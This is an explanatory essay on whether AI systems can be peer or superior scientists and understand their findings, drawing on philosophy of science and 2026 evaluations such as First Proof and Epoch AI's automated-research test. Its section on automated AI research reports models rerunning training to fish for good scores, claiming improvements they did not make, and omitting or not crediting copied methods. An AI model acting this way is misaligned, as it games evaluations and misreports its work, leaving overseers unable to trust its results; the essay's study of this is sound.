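# AI systems as peer or superior scientists, and what it would mean for them to explain their findings to people

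## Prediction, explanation and understanding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific results that people had sought for decades. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. AI systems also prove mathematical theorems. But scientists who get a correct answer from a machine can still lack what philosophers of science call scientific understanding, which means grasping how and why something happens well enough to see the consequences of a theory and use it in new cases.

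Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts how a particle collision will turn out, what a chemical reaction will yield and what a given protein does, but gives no reasons. It would transform technology, since a chemist could use it to compare a million candidate battery materials and make only the best one. Krenn and colleagues think scientists would still be dissatisfied, because they would want to see how the predictions come about and develop a feeling for what follows in concrete situations. If chemists could not apply the principle behind the new battery material elsewhere without a fresh computation, they would have made a discovery but gained no understanding.

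The chemist could also ask the oracle about the next material and get an accurate answer. But the oracle answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask, and a chemist who has no idea why one material stores energy well has little to guide the choice of the next question.

### Four things to keep apart

An engineer heating a closed steel cylinder of gas can correctly predict the pressure inside from a table that lists a pressure for each temperature, from one atmosphere at 300 kelvin (27 °C) to two atmospheres at 600 kelvin. Her predictions would be just as correct if the table's author had guessed every entry and been lucky.

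Knowing that something is true requires good grounds as well as a right answer. Once the engineer has checked the table against a gauge many times, she knows that the pressure of a gas at fixed volume rises in proportion to its temperature in kelvin, though she may have no idea why.

An explanation is an account of why something happens. The Physics Classroom's *Explaining Ideal Gas Behavior* uses the kinetic theory of gases to give the usual explanation of why heating a gas at a fixed volume raises its pressure. A gas consists of particles in constant motion, and their average energy of motion is proportional to the temperature. In a hotter gas the particles move faster, so they hit the container walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure.

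A student can memorise that paragraph without understanding it. Newman (2012) illustrates this with rainbows in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*. A novice who memorises the law of refraction, the starting conditions and the conclusion that a rainbow appears has only a series of facts, much as someone who memorises one grandmaster game has not learned how to beat a grandmaster. The novice does not yet grasp the explanation. Someone who does shows it by drawing consequences from the explanation, answering "what if" questions and applying it to new cases. For example, a student who grasps the kinetic explanation can work out what would happen if half the gas leaked away before the heating began.

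People show their understanding partly through the predictions they make, but Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that understanding and prediction are not the same. Other things being equal, a person who can predict more, and more precisely, understands better. But someone may anticipate how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words, as an old stoker may sense when a boiler is about to blow its valve. Science also requires the ability to explain.

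### Hempel, Friedman and Kitcher

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science studied explanation and left understanding aside. The most influential of them, Carl Hempel, proposed the deductive-nomological model, on which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular conditions. For the cylinder, the law is that pressure at fixed volume is proportional to temperature, the condition is that someone has doubled the temperature, and the conclusion is that the pressure has doubled. The explanation does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science, and therefore outside the scope of the philosophy of science. He had some reason to, because the prevailing idea of understanding in his day, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, was a subjective sense of understanding, which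 people can have about a theory that is wrong.

A deduction of Hempel's kind can fail to explain why something is so. The one about the cylinder only restates the engineer's table as a law. Newman gives a clearer example, a flagpole and its shadow. Anyone can deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

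Michael Friedman addressed this gap in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). He argued that a deduction gives people grounds to expect an event, but that understanding comes from reducing the number of independent phenomena that science has to accept as brute facts. For example, kinetic theory lets a physicist accept one picture of moving particles and derive from it the laws for heating and squeezing a gas, which she would otherwise have to accept separately. Friedman's way of spelling out the reduction failed, but Philip Kitcher developed the idea in 1981. In his version, a theory unifies phenomena when scientists can derive many different ones using the same few patterns of argument.

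The physicist Lord Kelvin tested whether one understands a subject in physics by asking, "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Erwin Schrödinger, also a physicist, looked for theories that people can visualise. Mechanical models failed for quantum theory, which made it hard to use Kelvin's test as a standard for all of physics.

### De Regt and Dieks's two criteria

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks drew a more general lesson from this history. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, which they circulated in 2003 and published in 2005, de Regt and Dieks treat the causal and the unifying conceptions as compatible. Mechanical models, pictures and unification are all tools for understanding, and which of them works depends on the scientists and the period. Their account has two criteria, which de Regt restated in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*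 (2017):

- **Criterion for Understanding Phenomena.** Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if there is an explanation of P that rests on an intelligible theory T and meets two basic standards, empirical adequacy (it fits the observations) and internal consistency.
- **Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories.** A theory T is intelligible for scientists in a context C if, in at least one of T's representations, they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

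According to Krenn and colleagues, the 2005 version of the first criterion was looser, stating that a phenomenon can be understood if an intelligible theory of it exists. The second criterion uses "if" rather than the first's "if and only if", so it allows that a theory might be intelligible in some other way.

The gas example shows how the criteria work together. One representation of kinetic theory is a picture of tiny spheres flying about in a box. Heating the box speeds up the spheres, so they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If the lid is a sliding piston, the faster spheres strike it more often and push it higher. Daniel Bernoulli described this case in the eighteenth century, and Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties* retells it. Pushing the piston in without heating the gas leaves the spheres less room, so they reach the walls more often and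 the pressure again rises. This reasoning takes no arithmetic, so the theory is intelligible to someone who can reason this way.

The exact treatment comes afterwards. UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* gives the relation

PV = ⅓ N m v²

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of one molecule and v² the average of the squared speed. The square has a simple source. A molecule that moves twice as fast delivers twice the push at each hit, and it also returns to the wall twice as often, which makes four times the pressure. The ideal gas law states that PV = NkT, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is a constant. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives m v² = 3kT. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the average squared speed and doubles the pressure, while the typical speed goes up by a factor of only about 1.4.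 These numbers agree with the engineer's table, which is the empirical adequacy that the first criterion demands. She could also have got them by typing values into PV = NkT, and if that were all she could do, the second criterion would give no reason to call the theory intelligible to her.

The phrase "in a context C" matters because a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use it. Kinetic theory, for example, is intelligible to a chemistry student but would not have been when she was ten.

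Some critics think de Regt's account of understanding asks too little, but Newman thinks it asks too much. Someone who follows an explanation of why aeroplanes stay up, and sees that the conclusion follows, surely understands why they do, even if that person is hopeless at producing derivations. Newman anticipates the reply that de Regt asks only for qualitative consequences, but doubts that it helps, because a real calculation of lift involves adding up the pressure over the entire surface of the aircraft. The objection works against de Regt's remark, in a 2009 paper, that understanding requires the skill to construct deductive arguments. It is weaker against the criterion itself, because someone who has followed the explanation of lift should be able to see, without calculating an integral, that a larger wing produces more of it.

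Others find the account too permissive. The reviewer of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that a just-so story made up after the event can be consistent, fit the observations and be easy to reason with. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts the shadow explains the height of the flagpole. (A builder might have chosen the height to cast a shadow of a certain length.) More fundamentally, de Regt needs explanation to be an aim of science in its own right, and the reviewer finds no clear argument for that in the book. Many empiricists value explanations only as a means of getting the observations right, and they would have no complaint against the oracle.

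Newman also objects that the criteria give a way to recognise understanding but leave open what it consists of in the mind. Krenn and colleagues consider this a strength, because they can judge whether scientists have understood something by what those scientists can do with it, without inspecting how they became able to do it.

### Three roles for AI in science

Krenn and colleagues collected dozens of scientists' accounts of how computers had helped them find new ideas, and sorted them using de Regt and Dieks's criteria. They distinguish three roles for computers.

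A system acts as a **computational microscope** when it shows people what experiments cannot yet observe. The example given is a simulation that followed the motion of the atoms in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. It revealed new functions of the sugar chains on the protein and showed that these chains behave differently in its open and closed forms. The finding changed how biologists think about such sugars and gave them ways to analyse similar systems without running the full simulation. By the second criterion, people turned the data into understanding by taking that last step.

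A system can be a **source of inspiration** by producing something surprising that people then work out. A program that searched for new experiments in quantum optics found one with considerably more entanglement than its makers expected. (Entangled particles show correlations that classical physics cannot explain.) The physicists studied the design, found the principle behind it and could then produce entanglement in a new way without the program. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, date this discovery to 2017 and add that it usually takes weeks to understand a design found by a computer. Krenn's group then read de Regt's book and built its main idea into a new algorithm, Theseus, introduced in 2021. Theseus represents each experiment as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and removes what the result does not need. When it solved a problem about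 entangling qubits, the simplest quantum systems, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complex systems. This evidence comes from the tool's own inventors, but it shows that intelligibility can be a design goal.

An **agent of understanding** would gain new scientific understanding by itself and could pass it to people. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example in their survey or in the literature, and they proposed a test based on teaching that people might use to recognise one.

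### Opacity and formal proof

AlphaFold is a real system that comes close to the oracle, and Krenn and colleagues describe it as one. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, explain that AlphaFold 2 learned from a nearly complete library of known structures for single protein units, and that it learned the results of folding without the physics that produces them. It can accurately predict the fold of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, even though that chain would never take this shape in nature on its own or without heme, the iron-bearing molecule it holds.

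It is also hard to find out how such a model reaches its answers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process **epistemically opaque** to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result. A process may be opaque to one person and clear to another, or become clear later. A neural network computes its output from millions of numerical weights, or trillions in the largest models. Training adjusts these weights automatically, and nobody can tell which patterns the network uses just by reading them.

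An opaque model leaves two questions unanswered: why it gave a particular output, and why the protein folds as it does. The oracle story tends to treat these as one question, but scientists can answer the second without answering the first. In the 2017 case, the physicists found the new principle by studying the experiment, and it would have been just as useful to them if the search program had been opaque. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart makes the related point that scientists can increase their understanding by using AI to improve their own skills.

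In mathematics, people can be certain of a result and able to inspect every step of its proof, yet still not understand it. In a **formal proof**, every step is written in a logical language, so that a program can check that it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Where an ordinary proof might say "by the usual argument", a formal proof has to supply the argument. People or AI systems write formal proofs in a **proof assistant**, a program such as Lean that also checks them. Anyone can inspect any line of the proof, but there may be hundreds of thousands, and a mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted it knows that the theorem is true but not why.

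## What would make an AI system a peer or a superior scientist

An AI system that writes formal proofs does part of a mathematician's job. Whether that makes it the mathematician's equal depends on what "equal" means. Philosophers who study disagreement call two people **epistemic peers** on a question if they have the same evidence about it and are equally reliable at judging such evidence. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out what every diner owes on a shared restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Until they recheck, neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. The philosopher Thomas Kelly replies that the friend who did the sum correctly still has the better-supported answer. If one friend had used a calculator, she would be the other's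 superior on this question, and he should accept her figure.

Adam Elga defines someone as your peer on a question if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. This definition compares only the chances of error, so it can apply to a chemist and an AI system even though they almost never have the same evidence. The system has read far more papers, while the chemist has seen what the flask looks like when a reaction goes wrong. Supposing a disagreement can change the chances of error. A system may be right about 99 lines of a proof in every 100, but if its errors are concentrated in the hard steps, a mathematician who disagrees with it about a hard step should put its chance of being right far below 99%. A thousand copies of one model that agree do not count as a thousand peers, since they share their training and probably many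 of their mistakes.

### The tasks of research

An AI system needs more than reliability to be a scientist. The oracle would be more reliable than any chemist, but it never chooses a question. A **peer scientist** is therefore a system that is about as reliable and original as human experts across the main tasks of research in a field. A **superior scientist** is one that clearly exceeds the best human experts at those tasks.

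Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, divides research into constructing questions, generating hypotheses and verifying them. Takagi defines research as an attempt to produce knowledge that is new to some society. This makes choosing a question difficult for a machine, because it has to identify what people do not yet know. A system that copies human methods may uncover only what is new to itself. A slightly finer division has six tasks: choosing questions, forming hypotheses, designing and running tests, proving, judging results, and explaining them. For AI research alone, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

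A system can be far ahead of people at one task and useless at another. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any biologist could, but it has no part in deciding which protein is worth studying. People can be uneven in this way too. A good statistician may never have chosen a research question, and colleagues still treat her as a scientist, but she works in a group that covers the other tasks. A system that is supposed to do research without such a group has to cover them itself.

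### Four kinds of superiority

"Better than human scientists" can mean several things:

- **Speed and volume.** The system does what experts can do, but faster or more often.
- **Reach.** It solves problems that experts cannot, because the search is too large or the necessary knowledge is scattered over too many fields.
- **Judgement.** It is better at telling which questions are worth asking, which approaches to drop and when a result is good enough.
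- **New concepts.** It introduces definitions or theories that change how other scientists think about the subject.

Speed and volume are the easiest to observe. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected public records of discoveries in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. The clearest change is in security flaws. People reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in the whole of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. Of those 36, 15 are credited to AI or to firms that use it, and 12 of those 15 have the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of discoveries can therefore grow faster than their importance. METR found a smaller acceleration in mathematics and, up to August, none in seven long-running records for the efficiency of algorithms. AI agents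 gathered these data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

A fast system with poor judgement can solve hard problems by making many attempts, provided there is an easy and reliable way to identify the one that worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 attempts.

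### The Nobel Turing Challenge and the relativity test

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano has proposed a challenge for 2050 that he calls the **Nobel Turing Challenge**. The goal is to build a highly autonomous AI system that makes some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize and does science so well that people could not tell it apart from the best human scientists.

Prize committees can reward one success regardless of failures, so a system that made one great discovery among ten thousand false claims could earn a prize, though no laboratory would treat it as a peer. Committees also often wait decades to see whether a discovery lasts, and they honour people, as they did with the prize for AlphaFold. The comparison with human scientists has a different weakness, which is that the ability that makes a system superior, such as testing a million hypotheses in a day, might also make it easy to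 tell apart from any human.

Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI system can come up with new concepts by training it only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The graders would have to examine the theory as well as its predictions. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1894 Asaph Hall matched the shift by raising the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law to slightly more than 2. A system that made the same change would predict Mercury's orbit correctly without the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

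Krenn and colleagues object to such tests in general. Researchers have built systems that rediscover the Sun-centred picture of the planets or the equations of motion, but they knew what they were looking for. That knowledge may have shaped the systems, even unconsciously, for instance through how the researchers chose to represent the data. Cutting off the training data in 1911 doesn't remove all such help, because someone still has to tell the system to work on gravity. That was not an obvious choice in 1911, and Max Planck advised Einstein against it.

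The objection applies more to successes than to failures. If a system fails even though its designers knew the answer and might have unintentionally helped it, the failure is still informative.

### Automated AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October, describes what amounts to a small relativity test. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

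GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one in its report. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Even apart from the low scores, this counts against considering either model a peer, because a colleague whose every result needs rechecking is not a reliable source of evidence.

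SDPO is a hard method to match. It worked well enough to publish, and most human teams with the same computing budget would probably not have matched it either. The test also becomes less informative once models have learned about SDPO in training. By the time Epoch AI had finished writing up the test, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, and it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Even these newer models did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

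Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had researchers judge agents' work instead of scoring it against a fixed measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables was given earlier. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's questions for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

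The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed Kirgis and colleagues, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. Most of the collaborators whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The failures came later. The agent working on personas planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called the step from a few failed signals to "there are no signals" a huge leap.

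AI reviewers also gave the agents many of the complaints that the human experts later made, but mixed the fatal ones with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. So the systems could identify faults in the work but not tell which ones mattered. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether the AI reviewers were recognising bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

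Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that a machine had written what they were reading. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and later tests also found weaknesses. In November 2026 METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

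AI may still contribute a lot to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the estimate is compatible with the rejected papers, because a laboratory whose engineering takes a fraction of the time can move much faster even if people still decide what to work on and what to believe.

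### First Proof

AI systems have done much better where the question is fixed and the answer is a proof. The best-controlled evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Each system received the problems once, with no further help, and had 24 hours. About thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

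At least one of the four systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning that its solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. On two more problems, at least one solution had a promising approach but needed serious repair. The best single system gave six or seven basically correct answers, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, and Nature judged that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

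The problems that took people longest were not always the hardest for the AI systems. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of his time. But one system solved a problem about random heat flow that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the three, said the problem had needed the right mix of people, since some had the main idea and others knew how to prove the necessary estimates. The system found a different route, which impressed the referees. This is a modest example of reach, because one system had knowledge that people had to form a team to bring together.

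Another problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had worked on intermittently for about four years. Schwartz wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the variant, all by translating his published proof of the original conjecture. Several of the solutions reused his terms and labels, in places line by line, without citing him.

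The referees also noticed that AI solutions tended to treat the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the claim. On Elga's definition, this matters more than the overall score, because a mathematician who disagrees with the system will usually do so about a hard step, where the system was least reliable.

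First Proof covers only part of a mathematician's work. The project's first paper, *First Proof* (2026), excludes choosing questions, making new definitions and developing theories, and Abouzaid and colleagues still have no proposal for measuring those abilities. In one of the ten problems, Sucharit Sarkar asked whether every object in a certain family of geometric objects is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Sarkar explained that the novelty lay in the definition of these objects, whose properties are fairly easy to work out once one understands it. The systems received that definition in the question, so the problem did not test whether they could devise it.

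### Navier–Stokes and the problem of credit

The First Proof systems date from May 2026, and later ones have gone further. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. The computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which comes to roughly a century of agent time. No person or group had solved the problem in decades of trying, so this is superiority in both speed and reach. (In November AI also had a part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.)

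Whether the system did it alone is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of the harder case, which has no outside force. They had a great deal of help from AI, and Terence Tao described the proof on his blog.

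The proof is correct whoever had the idea, but its value as evidence about the system depends on who had it. As an invented example, suppose that experts could name a hundred plausible approaches and that each took 10,000 agents 88 hours to explore. Trying them one after another would take about a year. A person's brief remark that one of them looked promising could save nearly all of that time without leaving a trace in the finished proof.

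A finding in biology led to a similar dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

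Takagi considers a system more autonomous the less human involvement, design and preparation it needs. But nobody observes all of that involvement. METR's survey of discoveries quotes several developers who say they gave their systems only a generic instruction, and points out that expertise can still enter through the choice of problem, the training and the checking of solutions. Tao adds that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made and how much people helped. Without that information, a claim that "AI solved this problem" is incomplete.

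First Proof was designed to deal with this. The organisers ran every system on their own machines and published the logs, and the contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems beforehand, except through services that keep no data. But this works only for problems that somebody has already solved and kept secret. For open problems, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging the whole recorded process, including the models, the computing and each human intervention, and not just the finished proof. Such a record would settle part of the Navier–Stokes dispute, but it would not show what the people who chose the approach had heard beforehand.

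### Why laboratory science is slower

The enzyme search took 21 hours, but by early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Finding out requires experiments with living cells, and the cells limit how fast those experiments can go. Ross King and colleagues met this limit in 2009 with Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each lasted up to five days because the yeast had to grow. Similarly, a medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, even if a very capable AI system designs it.

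In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof on any computer without the delay of an experiment, so developers can run thousands of agents and keep whatever proofs pass. They can also train a system on millions of attempts, since each one is quickly marked as valid or invalid. An experiment uses up materials and machine time, and its result may be wrong because of a contaminated sample, so other laboratories have to repeat it. AlphaFold's predictions can replace some experiments, but it was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and most questions in biology have no comparable data.

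The kind of superiority worth having depends on how quickly hypotheses can be tested. A system whose hypotheses are right 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success. A mathematician can make that many attempts, but a laboratory that can run ten tests at once, each lasting three months, would need seven and a half years. If better judgement raised the success rate to 20%, 14 attempts would be enough, and the same laboratory would finish in six months.

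## Whether a machine can itself understand

A system whose hypotheses are right one time in five has learned something about its subject, but perhaps only patterns in old data. Krenn and colleagues think that predicting new data points from old ones does not amount to understanding. They propose two conditions for saying that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

- **Application.** The system can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact computation, and can use them in a new context.
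- **Teaching.** The system can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

The application condition adapts de Regt and Dieks's criterion for an intelligible theory and adds the requirement of a new context. Krenn and colleagues present each condition as sufficient for understanding, so a system that meets neither may still understand in some way that the conditions miss.

Theseus, the program for designing quantum experiments, found a new interference effect. Krenn and colleagues say that even if Theseus had applied the effect to other problems by itself, it would not have been clear that the program understood the effect, because it would still have lacked an explanation in terms of quantum theory.

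### The Scientific Understanding Test

Krenn and colleagues suggest testing whether a machine understands a theory by seeing whether it can pass that understanding on to a person, as scientists do with each other. In their **Scientific Understanding Test**, a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has scientific understanding.

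Suppose an AI teacher tells a student that water boils when its vapour pushes outward as hard as the surrounding air pushes in, so water on a high mountain, where the air pressure is lower, boils below 100 °C. The student asks whether a stronger flame would cook pasta faster up there. The teacher says no, because a stronger flame makes the water boil away sooner without making it hotter. The referee then asks each of them two questions the lesson didn't cover: why food cooks faster in a pressure cooker, and what happens to a glass of lukewarm water in a jar when a pump removes the air. The student works out that trapped steam raises the pressure in the cooker, so the water gets hotter before it boils, and that the water in the jar will boil without any heating. The AI passes if its answers are about as good as the student's.

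An agent of understanding must gain new understanding. Passing a test about boiling would not show that an AI had done this, because boiling is textbook physics. Whether an understanding is new depends on whether it is compared with what one scientist, a field or the whole of science already understands. Krenn and colleagues think an agent of understanding would have to judge for itself whether its understanding is new, at least within its own field.

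Krenn and colleagues' test also doesn't require the teacher's explanation to be true, so a machine could pass by teaching a false theory well. An AI could teach the old theory that heat is a weightless fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. The student could then explain why a heated gas expands as well as the teacher could. Krenn and colleagues accept this because some philosophers have argued that false theories can give genuine understanding. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, but oceanographers still use it to understand the tides.

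### Hard cases

A brilliant chemist who lectures badly may teach her students little, even though she understands chemistry. She is not a counterexample to the teaching condition, because she can meet the application condition instead. But Krenn and colleagues also write that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and the chemist shows that the same claim about people is false. The fault may also lie with the student, as *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) points out, so a good teacher with a bad learner would fail the test.

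A recording of a good lecture can teach an expert something new, but it understands nothing. Krenn and colleagues could reply that the recording does not transfer *its* understanding, because it has none. But then scientists would need to know whether a machine understands before they could apply the teaching condition, which would make the condition useless as a check. A recording would fail the full test, because the referee also questions the teacher and a recording cannot answer. If a language model trained on thousands of textbooks lacks understanding, that is harder to detect, because the referee will struggle to think of a question about boiling that none of the books covers. The test should therefore be most informative when the machine teaches something it has just discovered.

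The phrase "without exact computation" causes a different difficulty. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers to produce every answer, even a qualitative one such as "the pressure will rise". If that arithmetic counts as exact computation, a network could never meet the application condition, but if only solving the theory's equations counts, it can easily meet that part of the condition. Krenn and Champion concede in 2026 that this phrase makes de Regt and Dieks's definition hard to apply directly to AI. That is why Krenn's group turned the definition into a test of teaching, but every trial needs a student and a referee, and they regret that the method cannot be scaled up. They leave open whether anyone can find a measure of understanding that a computer could calculate.

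### Understanding as a set of abilities

Barman and colleagues, one of whom is de Regt himself, set out to make understanding measurable. Their argument starts from how people judge each other. A physics teacher finds out whether a student understands pendulums by setting an exam, not by examining the student's brain. Different mechanisms might produce the same abilities, so the fact that a machine works differently from a brain is no reason to deny that it understands. Barman and colleagues conclude that scientists should assess machines as they assess people, by what they can do. They also treat understanding as a matter of degree, with three levels that correspond to three kinds of question:

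- **What-questions** show whether the agent has the relevant information. What is the pressure in the cylinder at 600 kelvin?
- **Why-questions** show whether it can put together an explanation. Why does heating the gas raise the pressure?
- **What-if questions** show whether it can use the explanation. What would the pressure have been if half the gas had leaked away first?

An agent that can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but the reverse does not hold. Barman and colleagues propose that experts in each field write such questions, keep the answers off the internet and combine their tests into a shared Scientific Understanding Benchmark. To detect new understanding, a field could list what-if questions that nobody can yet answer, record an AI system's answers, and mark them once scientists know the correct ones.

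They would also change Krenn's test. If the teacher and the student are wrong in the same way, a referee may be unable to tell their explanations apart, and the teacher passes. The outcome may also depend on who the referee is. In the revised version, the student takes different tests on the same material before and after the lesson, and the rise in the score measures how well the teacher passed on the understanding. A separate test measures the teacher's own understanding. The mumbling chemist would then score high for understanding and low for teaching, while the recorded lecture would score low for understanding and high for teaching. The caloric teacher would also lose marks, because the revised test requires explanations that fit the observations and correct answers to what-if questions. According to the caloric theory, a cannon barrel should eventually run out of heat if someone keeps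 drilling it, but this doesn't happen.

### Stuart's case for skill and responsibility

The philosopher Michael Stuart thinks that abilities are not enough. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, points out that someone with sharp eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but does not understand more. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray has something better, a skill. She learned it through deliberate practice, she controls how she uses it, and she deserves credit for it. Stuart uses "pragmatic understanding" for the possession of such skills, and argues roughly as follows:

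1. An agent has pragmatic understanding of a system only if it has the skills to manipulate that system successfully for its goals and is responsible for having gained them.
2. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it.
3. Current and near-future algorithms have neither. AlphaFold is not aware of what a protein is, and an algorithm is a set of rules, with no purposes of its own.
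4. These algorithms therefore lack pragmatic understanding.
5. Grasping an explanation is itself a skill, so in many cases, especially in science, they cannot understand why something happens either.

In Stuart's view, a laboratory that uses AlphaFold can still have pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because the program contributes abilities and the people contribute skill and responsibility.

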